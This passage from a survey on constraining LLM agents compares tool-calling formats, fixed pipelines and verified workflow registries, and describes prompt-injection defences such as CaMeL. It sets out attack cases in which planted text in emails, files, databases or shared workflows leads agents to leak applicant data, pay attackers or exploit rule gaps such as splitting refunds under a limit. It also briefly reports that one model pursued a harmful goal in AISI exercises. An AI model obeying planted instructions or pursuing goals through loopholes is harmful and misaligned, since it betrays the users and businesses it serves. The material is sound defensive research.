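*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 newer models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of the models, which gained about four percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code.

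The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points. They wrote the characters that stand for a line break instead of starting a new line, so any script longer than one line crashed. Because of these losses, the average over all 14 models was slightly lower with code, at 77.0% compared with 78.6%. Developers should therefore test each model before switching it to code.

Code helped most with very large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when it had to make between 70 and 72 of them at once in JSON, but it still made all 100 in code. On tasks where each call depended on the one before, six models did better with code, seven did worse and one did equally well. Patel and colleagues report that code scored 18.8 points higher on chains of 12 or more calls.

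Each tool in this test only returned the inputs it received, and a model that wrote code had to calculate any intermediate results itself. The test therefore measures how well models write calls, but it is weak evidence of how well they respond to unexpected results.

In the recall example, the agent can handle a batch that no workflow in the library covers. The runtime can still check each refund the agent's code requests, so the shop gives up little control over refunds.

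CodeAct also lets the agent use existing Python packages without anyone writing a special tool, which Wang and colleagues count as a benefit. This benefit is harder to reconcile with such checks, because code with that much freedom could bypass a check on `issue_refund`.

### Software repair

Programmers often can't tell in advance what a repair will involve. They may run the program, read an error message, realise that the cause lies in another file and start searching again. This makes software repair a natural task for agents that choose their own steps, yet a fixed pipeline could rival them.

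*Agentless* (2024) describes that pipeline, which has three phases.

1. To locate the fault, a model picks out suspicious files from an outline of the project, and a search adds files that resemble the bug report. The model then narrows these down to particular functions or lines.
2. To repair it, the model writes several alternative patches.
3. To validate the patches, the model writes tests that reproduce the bug. The software runs these along with the project's existing tests and submits the highest-ranked patch.

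The model makes every judgement about the code but doesn't choose which phase comes next, so it can't return to an earlier one. If the first phase misses the faulty file, every patch will change the wrong code, and the last phase can only choose the least bad of them.

*PatchPilot* (2025) kept the three-step search, which it describes as more stable and efficient than asking a model to find the faulty lines directly. It also notes that free agents are expensive because they carry a growing history through the search. But some bug reports contain little more than an error message, and the search often returned a few lines without the context needed to fix them. Within the first phase, PatchPilot therefore gives the model extra tools for exploring the code and adds a step in which it reviews what it has found, while keeping the order of the phases fixed.

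Fixed pipelines were still in use at the end of 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) presents a family of models that repair software with a simplified version of Agentless. Its designers chose this pipeline so that the model would devote more of its reasoning to the repair and reinforcement learning would focus on writing patches. Those are good reasons to use a pipeline in training, but they don't show that a pipeline fixes more bugs than a free agent would.

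Benchmark scores can't easily settle that question. A recent free agent may beat an older pipeline simply because it uses a better model. The usual test, SWE-bench Verified, in which systems fix real bugs from public projects, also has serious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

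Faulty tests and training on the test problems could both distort a comparison between the two designs. An agent that has already seen a problem may go straight to the right file, in which case it hardly matters whether its designer allowed it to search again.

### Can a system be both flexible and predictable?

*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews about what industrial researchers want from AI systems that run scientific workflows. The 18 experts interviewed came from nine companies and one independent consultancy, in fields such as food, packaging and specialty chemicals. They wanted to describe a goal in ordinary language and try variations quickly, but they also wanted any calculation that entered the scientific record to be repeatable. One chemistry team distinguished "playing with a chatbot" from the organisation's real scientific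 work.

The researchers counted 527 mentions of themes they associate with predictable execution and 300 of themes they associate with flexibility. But 191 of the 527 concerned connections to existing databases and laboratory software, which a flexible system needs just as much. The interviews are better evidence that people want both qualities than that they prefer one.

The researchers then had ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on two scales, in five separate sessions per model. The first scale, execution determinism, runs from generated code with no formal check to explicit workflows that software validates in advance. The second, conversational flexibility, runs from no conversational interface to free-form language that drives actions "with minimal structural constraint". The table gives the average of the 15 scores for some of the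 systems.

| System | Determinism | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT-style autonomous agents | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| LangChain, a framework for building agents | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI's tool calling | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Microsoft's Copilot Studio | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Dataiku, a data-analysis platform | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| AWS Step Functions, a workflow engine | 5.0 | 1.3 |

Strickland and colleagues conclude that no system achieves both high flexibility and high determinism. That is true if "high" means 5 on both scales, but OpenAI's tool calling and Copilot Studio both score about 4 on each scale, which could support a more optimistic conclusion.

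The scales also make perfect scores on both measures nearly impossible. A system must let language drive actions with few structural limits to score 5 for flexibility, and must run only explicit, validated workflows to score 5 for determinism. The researchers concede that the trade-off they found is partly built into these designs, and that their own proposed system would score below 5 for flexibility.

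Using three models as judges doesn't remove this problem. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.80 for determinism and 0.98 for flexibility. But judges who apply the same definitions can agree even if the definitions are poor. The judges also worked from public documentation, so nobody measured how often a system repeated a result or refused a request. They disagreed about some well-known products, too. ChatGPT gave Apache Airflow, a workflow engine, 3 for determinism in all five of its sessions, while the other two models gave it 5 in eight of the ten sessions between them.

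Eight of the ten researchers work for Intellegens, which sells machine-learning software, and they recruited the experts from its customers. According to the study, the system it proposes is not one of the company's products.

In that system, a model discusses the task freely with the user but can run only workflows from a validated registry. If a scientist asks it to repeat an analysis with a different validation method, the system changes only that setting, checks the workflow again and runs it. The scientist can then be sure that nothing else changed between the two results, whereas freshly generated code might introduce unintended differences. Success rates don't measure this benefit of restriction.

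Strickland and colleagues identify limited coverage as the main drawback. If the registry lacks a suitable workflow, the system must refuse or send the user to have one written. They expect this to happen most in frontier research, where scientists most need flexibility, but they have not yet measured how often it would happen. One of the experts estimated that about three quarters of the work of developing new formulations consists of recombining known components with small changes. If that holds elsewhere, a registry that lets people swap individual steps could cover far more tasks than the same number of rigid workflows. The researchers also suggest letting a model draft new registry entries, which would have to pass the same automatic checks as entries written by people.

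## What can still go wrong on a verified path?

A verified path rules out actions the specification forbids, even when an attacker tries to cause them. The agent can still do harm by using a permitted tool on the wrong order, serving the wrong goal, exploiting a gap in the rules or acting on facts that have changed since the check.

### Why attackers strengthen the case for restriction

An average error rate measures how an agent behaves on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose the input. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read during a task.

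Suppose the refund agent sends customer records to a stranger after one ordinary message in a million. That rate is an average over the shop's usual mail, but an attacker needs only one text that makes the leak much more likely. Even a text that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts.

If the shop's software lets the agent email only the customer whose case it is handling, the probability $p(x)$ that the agent emails anyone else is zero for every wording $x$.

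Better models resist known attacks, but they don't offer the same assurance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models without outside protection on 949 attacks each. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large study succeeded against every leading model tested.

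### How CaMeL fixes the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a well-studied attempt to make such attacks impossible. Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to handle the refund request in the latest email.

1. A planning model sees the staff member's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that reads the email, extracts the order number, checks eligibility, issues a refund if the check succeeds, and replies to the customer.
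2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the origins of the arguments with the shop's policies. One policy might forbid refunds to any account number that came from an email.

Text in the email can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a call that the program doesn't contain, such as one that deletes an order. The email can still supply a false order number, so CaMeL also needs policies on the arguments passed to calls.

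In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The tasks pair each of 16 user requests with nine attacks, giving 144 combinations. In 97 of these, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in the plan, so keeping the plan fixed should stop about two thirds of the attacks. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using calls already in the plan.

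A fixed plan can fail to restrict what an agent does. One of the 16 requests tells the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planning model sometimes responded with a program that could call whichever tool the file named. This let an attacker who controlled the file use any tool, and two attacks that should have been impossible succeeded when the policies were off.

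### The tasks CaMeL loses

With its policies on, CaMeL blocked all the banking attacks but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. Garby and colleagues attribute the loss to restrictions so strict that they make many tasks impossible.

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where the environment changes and the agent meets unfamiliar tools. The table shows the percentages of ordinary tasks completed and attacks that succeeded.

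| Benchmark and model | Tasks, unprotected | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, unprotected | Attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 87.3 | 29.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

The agent completed no tasks on AgentDyn, so its perfect security there means little. A plan written before the agent has seen the environment is probably a poor fit for one that is designed to change.

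These researchers were promoting a rival defence. *AgentSys* (2026), which also promotes one, reports a similar drop on AgentDojo, from 63.5% to 30.0%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance". Differences in models, policies and tool descriptions may explain some of the disagreement. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs an exact description of the output's format, which the standard benchmark doesn't supply.

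Fixing the plan in advance lowers task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on multi-step professional tasks, with several agents working together. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even the smaller drop is substantial, and it came from fixing the plan, since there were no policies to block calls.

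### When the enforcing software has gaps

CaMeL's protection holds only where its tracking works. Garby and colleagues found that when a branch depends on a secret, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it in that branch, even though leaving it unchanged can also reveal the secret. They also found that a retry loop outside the tracked code could leak information through the pattern of blocked and permitted attempts.

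*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without protection. With CaMeL's policies on, they still succeeded 23.1% of the time because a fault let untrusted data lose its label. A stricter tracking mode reduced the rate to zero.

Protecting each agent also doesn't guarantee that the group is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One queried a database, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but someone had planted an instruction in the database.

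The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

The fix was to send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction containing a tool's output. Averaged across the five models, the success rate of the 949 attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0% with the separate channels.

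### Valid calls with the wrong argument or goal

Xiong and colleagues give an example of a planted argument. A user asks an agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an email supplies an attacker's address, described as already verified. The tool is permitted, the address is well formed, and the user did ask to send the file. Their system, SecureGARD, holds the call while a contact lookup checks the address, then blocks the call because Dora's real address is different.

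The refund shop can similarly take the customer's email address and payment method from its own records. This works only for values that have a trusted source. A free-text field that contains executable code, like the SQL field in PlanCompiler, is much harder to check.

SecureGARD's results also show that an agent can take harmful actions even when the attack success rate is zero. In 26 of 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, the agent carried out an action that served the attacker's objective. None of the attacks achieved its full objective, so a benchmark that counts only complete attacks would miss all 26 runs.

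Checking where an argument came from cannot help when the user has asked the agent to trust the source. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file, the agent pays the attacker by doing exactly what the user requested. Garby and colleagues built an agent that resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and both failures involved this task. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases.

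The shop would face the same problem if it told its agent to refund every order listed in a supplier's recall notice. An altered notice could add orders for products that weren't faulty, and the agent would still check eligibility before each refund. The shop could require a person to confirm the list, but that person would need another way to find out which products the supplier had recalled.

Even without an attacker, an agent can choose a harmful goal, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's security exercises, and pursue it through actions the rules permit.

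### Rules that nobody wrote

If the shop requires staff approval for refunds above £50, an agent can issue 40 refunds of £49 and pay out £1,960 without asking anyone. Every refund is valid, and a search of the workflow finds no violation because no rule limits the total.

Some rules are also awkward to express in the system that enforces them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies examine one moment at a time, with no language for rules about a whole run. For example, the shop may want every customer who is refused a refund to receive an explanation eventually. A policy that runs before each tool call can block a bad email, but if the agent never tries to send the explanation, there is no email call for the policy to check.

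A shop can add a rule whenever it finds a gap, but it can't prove that its rules cover every harm. Rules learned from past runs have the same limitation. SecureGARD learns some of its rules this way, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on how well the training runs cover the possible situations.

### Facts that change after the check

An eligibility check can go out of date before the agent acts on it. If a colleague refunds order 1042 by telephone just after the check, the agent's refund will be a duplicate. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this problem in language-model agents, using an older term from computer security, "time of check to time of use". Its benchmark has 66 tasks in which an agent reads something and later acts on it. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a combination of three countermeasures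 reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

Agents that use a web browser are especially exposed to changes between a check and the action that follows. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the page can keep changing while the model interprets it and chooses an action, and that the browser offers no way to combine the check and the click into one indivisible step. Checking again just before the click leaves less time for the page to change, but doesn't eliminate the risk.

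A shop that controls its own database can close the gap, but it has to decide which changes matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of check. A version check rejects the action if the record has changed at all. A predicate check tests the facts that determine whether the action is allowed, at the moment the database is updated. If a customer corrects her telephone number after the eligibility check, a version check would needlessly block her refund, while a predicate check would allow it if the order is still eligible and unrefunded.

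### Approved actions with unapproved effects

Even a check run when an agent writes to a database may cover only the change the agent requested. Databases often contain triggers, programs that run automatically when a record changes. An agent might make an approved change, such as marking an invoice as paid, and unknowingly set off a trigger that also sends a notification.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, present EffectMatch, which checks the resulting changes as well as the call.

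1. Before the agent acts, the application lists the lasting changes it approves. The approval applies to one execution and expires if the relevant facts change.
2. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the operation could make a lasting change.
3. It runs the operation in a database transaction that it can still undo, and records all the changes, including those made by triggers.
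4. It compares the observed changes $E$ with the approved changes $A$. It saves them only if its record is complete and $E = A$, and otherwise undoes them.
5. It stores the decision, so that later steps can't continue as if a rejected operation had succeeded.

In one test case, which resembles the shop's refunds, a customer wants to cancel the unshipped part of an order. The approved result cancels a phone case, refunds 35 to the original payment methods and makes no change to the delivered phone. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the whole operation.

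The researchers independently wrote the approved results for 15 tasks and then introduced faults. On three database tasks, an existing rule checker that read the submitted commands blocked all nine unapproved writes visible in them but missed all 27 faults caused by hidden triggers. EffectMatch caught all 27.

The other 12 tasks involved shopping, customer support and travel. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 with incorrect results. A simpler system that undid changes only after an error message accepted all 117 incorrect results. EffectMatch also accepted 27 runs in which the agent repeated a write without changing the final result. The simpler system rejected 12 of those 27.

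A further comparison used 206 tasks, but the approved result for each was the saved outcome of an earlier correct run, which a shop handling a new request would not have. In 108 runs with live agents on six tasks, every proposed result was correct, so those runs tested only whether EffectMatch interfered with good work. EffectMatch initially failed to save three of the 54 results it handled, but saved them in reruns after a fix.

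These results are good evidence that the comparison works when the application can determine exactly what should change. That condition is hard to meet, and if the shop's code can work out the right item, amount and payment method in advance, it could often make the change without a model. EffectMatch would still be useful for catching triggers that the shop's developers had forgotten.

EffectMatch can't undo everything, either. If a payment company offers no way to inspect a transfer before it becomes final, EffectMatch can limit the request, check the result afterwards and stop later steps. If the company's reply never arrives, EffectMatch records the outcome as uncertain and blocks automatic retries because a retry might pay the customer twice.

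### Tampering with shared workflows

A workflow can also change after someone approves it and before an agent runs it. Some agents download workflows from a shared repository that builds them from records of other agents' successful runs. An attacker who controls the repository can delete, insert, alter or reorder steps for every agent that uses it.

Li, Chen and Li (2026) found in *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* that such changes reduced accuracy on mathematics, programming and fact-checking problems by up to 73 percentage points, to an average of about 17%.

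Their defence relies on trajectories, which are records of individual runs. Each contributing agent cryptographically signs its trajectory so that any later change can be detected. The repository filters out suspicious trajectories and stores the rest with the workflow they support. Before an agent executes a step, it downloads several trajectories that include the step and verifies their signatures. Software checks that the order of steps agrees, and a language model judges whether the step matches what the earlier agents did. The agent stops if too few trajectories support the step. Where the workflow branches, the agent downloads trajectories only for the branch it takes.

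On a mixture of the test problems, the method detected 80.5% of the tampered workflows and accepted 85.4% of the sound ones. A model that judged the workflows without signed records detected 49.2% and accepted 62.8%. The method still missed about one tampered workflow in five and rejected about one sound workflow in seven.

The signatures are reliable if attackers can't obtain the signing keys. Judging whether a workflow agrees with the signed records is less reliable, and in the main test a model with only 8 billion parameters did this. A signature also can't show that a run was correct. Li and colleagues assume that most contributors are honest and use a filter to remove bad records. On test sets where 90% of the records were sound, the filter's accuracy averaged 92.8%, only 2.8 percentage points higher than if it had accepted every record.

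A simpler option for a shop that writes its own workflows is to sign each one after verifying it and have the software refuse any whose signature doesn't match. For workflows from elsewhere, the shop can repeat the graph search after each download. The search would find a missing eligibility check, but not a refund limit that someone had raised from £50 to £500, unless the shop had a rule about the limit.

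### What "invalid actions are impossible" means

The claim that an agent can't take an invalid action is about a specification and the software that enforces it. It holds if the software applies the rules correctly and the agent has no route around it. We can separate the remaining risk by writing

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm from invalid actions}) + P(\text{harm from valid actions})$$

Perfect enforcement reduces the first term to zero but doesn't limit the second, which masking can increase. Suppose a model assigns 90% of its probability to harmless valid actions, 8% to harmful invalid ones and 2% to harmful actions that the rules allow. Masking the invalid actions raises the 2% to $0.02/0.92$, or about 2.2%, but cuts the total risk from 10% to 2.2%.

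That is a large improvement against accidental errors. But an attacker who learns which harmful actions the rules allow can write text that makes the model more likely to choose them. The 2.2% could then rise to nearly 100%, even if every action the agent takes is valid.

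## How should the choice between constraint and freedom be made?

A designer can set the level of freedom separately for each of an agent's actions. An agent can search a catalogue freely, for example, but still need a successful check before every refund. For each action, the designer can compare the average loss from errors with the cost of preventing them. If a single error could ruin the business, the average is a poor guide, and it's safer to make the action impossible.

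### Weighing each action

Suppose an action goes wrong with probability $p$ and each error costs $L$. A check that costs $k$ per action and prevents a share $d$ of the errors is worthwhile when

$$d\,p\,L > k$$

For example, an agent for a shop that sells expensive equipment might issue a wrong refund with probability 0.002, at a loss of $5,000. These errors cost an average of $10 per refund, so a $0.50 check that catches them all saves a net $9.50. Even a check that catches one wrong refund in ten would be worth its cost. A wrong product search might have a probability of 0.02 and waste $0.10, an average of $0.002 per search, so the same check would cost 250 times as much as it saved. A designer who considered only the probability of error would check searches before refunds.

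The value of $k$ should include the valid actions that a check delays or blocks. The value of $d$ can be small or even negative. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that predict the consequences of an action before it runs. Relying more heavily on the predictions didn't steadily improve safety, and it sometimes lowered task completion. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), unsafe financial transactions rose from 4.5% to 6.5% with a guardrail that evaluated only the agent's text.

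The loss $L$ depends heavily on whether someone can undo the action. If the agent attaches a note to the wrong order, the shop loses only the time it takes to notice and move it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That suggests many agents could run most of their actions without extensive checks. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and Claude judged which calls were irreversible. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, so when a refund agent looks up an order, checks it, pays the refund and emails the customer, up to half of its calls are irreversible.

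### When the average is a poor guide

Suppose the agent also has a tool that could delete the customer database. Each step has a one in 100 million chance of a disastrous call, which would lose $10 million. The average loss is $0.10 per step, so under the formula, a $0.50 check is not worth its cost. But an agent that takes 1.46 million steps a year would have about a 1.5% chance each year of bankrupting the shop.

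The shop couldn't confirm that probability either. It would need about 300 million steps without an incident, or two centuries of traffic, and an attacker could raise the probability at any time. Removing the tool barely limits the agent, because refunds never require it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for businesses in which one incident can cause severe damage. The researchers classified 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them. Of those, 95% needed only simple measures, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. The requirements they judged code could not enforce included rules about tone, invented information and what counts as an explicit request for compensation.

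On the airline tasks, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke an enforceable rule from 52% to 20%. Adding the guardrails cut it to zero because they reject exactly the calls that Hong and colleagues counted as violations, so the effect on task completion is more informative. With the guardrails, GPT-5's completion rate rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 68% to 70% for the airline agent, though the airline difference was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an error message and can try something else. Designers therefore give up little or nothing by enforcing rules like these.

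### CASEL

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, apply a similar comparison while the agent runs. Their software examines each proposed tool call and chooses one of six responses:

- execute the call directly
- verify it with a further check
- sandbox it, which means trying it where its effects can be undone
- ask the user to clarify the request
- ask a person to approve the call
- abstain.

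Let $\hat p$ be the estimated probability that the call is wrong, and $\hat c$ the estimated severity of the consequences, from 0 to 1. For each response $m$, $\gamma_m$ is the share of errors that would remain, $k(m)$ is the computing cost and $q(m)$ is the burden on people. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ convert these costs into the same units as harm. CASEL picks the available response with the lowest total:

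$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,\hat p\,\hat c + \lambda\,k(m) + \mu\,q(m)$$

Whether an action can be reversed determines which responses are available. For example, CASEL never sandboxes an irreversible commitment, and it uses human approval only for actions that can't simply be undone. Before comparing costs, it asks for clarification if the request is too ambiguous and looks up the facts again if they are out of date.

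The table applies the rule to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. It uses the simulation's assumptions that verification leaves 42% of errors, sandboxing 15% and approval 4%, with $\lambda = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.015$.

| Call | Severity | Direct | Verify | Sandbox | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.05 | **0.01** | 0.02 | – | – |
| Change a delivery address | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | **0.04** | – |
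| Issue a large refund | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | **0.06** |

CASEL would run the lookup directly, sandbox the address change and escalate the refund to a person. A system based only on the chance of error would handle all three the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with no language model. Each of the 20 repetitions had 6,000 runs of 20 actions, with failure probabilities and consequences drawn at random. In the table below, a severe error is a failed action with a severity of at least 0.45. The last four methods could choose from the same responses and used the same amount of computing, about half as much as verifying everything.

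| Method | Runs with a severe error | Runs with no error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Verify everything | 15.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Rank by probability of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Rank by severity | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Rank by probability × severity | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |

CASEL halved the rate of severe errors compared with ranking by probability alone. Multiplying probability by severity did slightly better on that measure, but sent about 45% more actions to people. The main benefit of CASEL's fuller calculation is therefore saving staff time.

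Most of the safety gain came from matching the response to the action's reversibility. When CASEL could only verify, severe errors rose to 15.5%. Giving each run a fixed budget of expected harm also backfired, with severe errors in 11.8% of runs. Once a run had used up its budget, the software spent effort on later actions that carried little risk. (A fixed cap on the money an agent can refund is a different measure, which this test didn't cover.)

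In a version where 10% of actions lacked some information about what the user wanted, asking clarifying questions reduced severe errors from 19.1% to 8.4%.

### What CASEL needs to know

CASEL's performance depends on the accuracy of its estimates. Halving its estimates of the probability of error raised severe errors from 7.0% to 16.6%. Halving its severity estimates raised them to 18.8%, and halving the effectiveness of every response raised them to 21.0%. CASEL still did better than ranking by probability in each of these tests.

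Real agents can underestimate their failures by this much. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to judge whether an attempt at a programming task had succeeded. Agents using GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of failure at 27% on average, but 65% of the attempts had failed. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro put it at 23%, but 78% had failed. These figures are for whole tasks, and estimates for single tool calls may be better or worse.

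CASEL corrects each raw estimate using records of how often past calls with that score failed. In the simulation, this removed about 95% of the calibration error, but the past and new actions came from the same source. A shop's records would be less useful after it changed its model or its customers began making different requests.

Guarantees also need a lot of data. Suppose the shop wants 90% confidence that the average loss from actions it executes directly is below some limit. With 40,000 records, the strictest limit that Zhang and colleagues could certify in every repetition was 0.014, four times the true average of 0.0035.

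The simulation's biggest weakness is that it assumes how effective each response is. Nobody measured whether approval removes 96% of errors, and a tired employee who approves everything would remove none. The simulation is good evidence that severity and reversibility should influence how much checking an action gets, but it doesn't show how many errors CASEL would prevent in a real shop.

### A deployed hybrid

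A designer can also make these choices in advance. Salesforce, which sells business software, includes a language called Agent Script in the latest version of its Agentforce product, generally available since February 2026. According to the company's documentation, a developer writes some instructions as code, which the software executes without a model, and others as prompts, which a model interprets.

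The company's example is a bank transfer.

1. The agent collects the two account numbers and the amount. Code checks that all three are present and that the amount is positive.
2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit. If it is too high, the model explains the options to the customer.
3. Code fetches the balance and confirms that the account has enough money.
4. If every check succeeds, code sets a variable called `validation_passed` to true. Only then does the software add the transfer tool to the list that it gives the model.
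5. The tool takes the account numbers and the amount from stored variables, so the model doesn't have to copy them from the conversation.

This is masking applied to whole tools. Salesforce warns that developers can undo its benefit by letting the model set the variable that unlocks a tool. The software also doesn't relock a tool after the model uses it, so the developer has to add code that does. Otherwise, `validation_passed` stays true and the model may call the tool repeatedly, which in this example could mean paying twice.

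Another pitfall is that the software skips code meant to run after the model has responded if the developer allows the model to show a tool's result directly to the customer. The company advises putting anything essential before the next model call instead.

Salesforce recommends code for finance, healthcare and insurance, where errors have serious consequences and auditors need a consistent record. It recommends leaving more decisions to the model in open-ended customer support and in new products whose processes are still changing. This advice fits the expected-loss comparison, but Salesforce explains the design of Agent Script without giving error rates, so readers can't judge from its account how well the design works.

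### How the set of permitted workflows can grow

A fixed library is less restrictive if the shop can safely add to it. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes freely generated code as appropriate while a method is still evolving, if someone independently verifies each new program. Once the method stops changing, the shop can turn it into a tested workflow.

1. When no workflow fits a request, the agent drafts one, and a program searches it for violations.
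2. The software runs the draft on a copy of the database, or asks a person to approve every change.
3. Staff or other agents test it on past requests and on deliberate attacks.
4. The shop adds it to the library, perhaps with a low refund limit at first.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) proposes to do this on a large scale. A user's agent would first search a shared store for a suitable workflow. If it found none, a team of software-engineering agents would gather requirements, compare designs, test the result against attacks and release it gradually. Human developers could review the workflow before it entered the store.

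Their example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in an email. An agent that plans its own steps has to search an inbox that may contain malicious messages. A team with more time might instead add a "Book this Recommendation" button to emails that mention a trusted booking site. If an attacker caused the model to misclassify an email, the worst result would be a misplaced button, because nothing happens until the user clicks it.

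While the team builds a new workflow, the agent can either improvise or make the user wait. Geambasu and colleagues accept that an improvised run is no safer than one by an ordinary agent. The expected-loss comparison suggests letting the agent improvise searches and drafts but making it wait for the tested workflow before it spends money.

The proposal has no experimental support. It rests on the hypotheses that automated engineering can produce more reliable workflows and that enough people will reuse them to cover the cost. If a workflow costs $F$ to build and saves $s$ per use, it pays for itself after $F/s$ uses. For example, a workflow that costs $300 and saves $0.50 per use needs 600 uses. The shop described earlier receives 1,000 kinds of request, with the second most common arriving half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. At 1,000 requests a day, a workflow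 for the most common kind would pay for itself in five days, but one for the rarest would take about 12 years. If 100 similar shops shared the workflow for the rarest kind, it would take about six weeks.

Sharing is therefore most valuable for unusual requests. The store's operator would do the engineering, but early users would bear some of the risk, because they would encounter faults that testing had missed. A shared store is also a more valuable target for attackers.

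### Learning workflows by trial and error

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents can build reusable workflows. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-4o attempt a web task and up to three variations of it, five times each. A model then used the failed attempts to write conditions to check before or after a step, and the successful ones to write a list of steps and ways to recover. For example, after entering a date, the agent must confirm that the page shows it. If a check fails, the agent retries up to three times and then asks the user for help.

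On fifteen tasks, the success rate rose from 24.2% without a workflow to 70.1% with one. A simple plan learned from successful runs reached 48.6%. Removing the workflow's recovery instructions lowered its success rate to 50.1%, so those instructions seem to account for much of the gain.

Liu and colleagues tested each workflow on the same family of tasks they had built it from, which is easier than handling a new request. They also used GPT-4o to judge the results, and its verdicts differed from a human reviewer's on 22% of the runs that both assessed. The improvement is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

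These workflows are only instructions to a model, so they don't rule out any action. The fifteen tasks also involved finding information, where a failed attempt does little harm. A shop couldn't let an agent learn to issue refunds by making 20 real attempts, so it would need a copy of its systems for the agent to practise on.

Building a workflow took 15 to 53 minutes of agent time for each of six tasks, though the attempts can run in parallel. Alternatively, users can correct the agent themselves. In one study, six people each spent about 15 minutes finding the faults in three failed runs and another 15 writing corrections. Their corrections raised the success rate by only about 5 points. One participant said writing such detailed instructions took longer than doing the task would have.

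### Do better models need fewer constraints?

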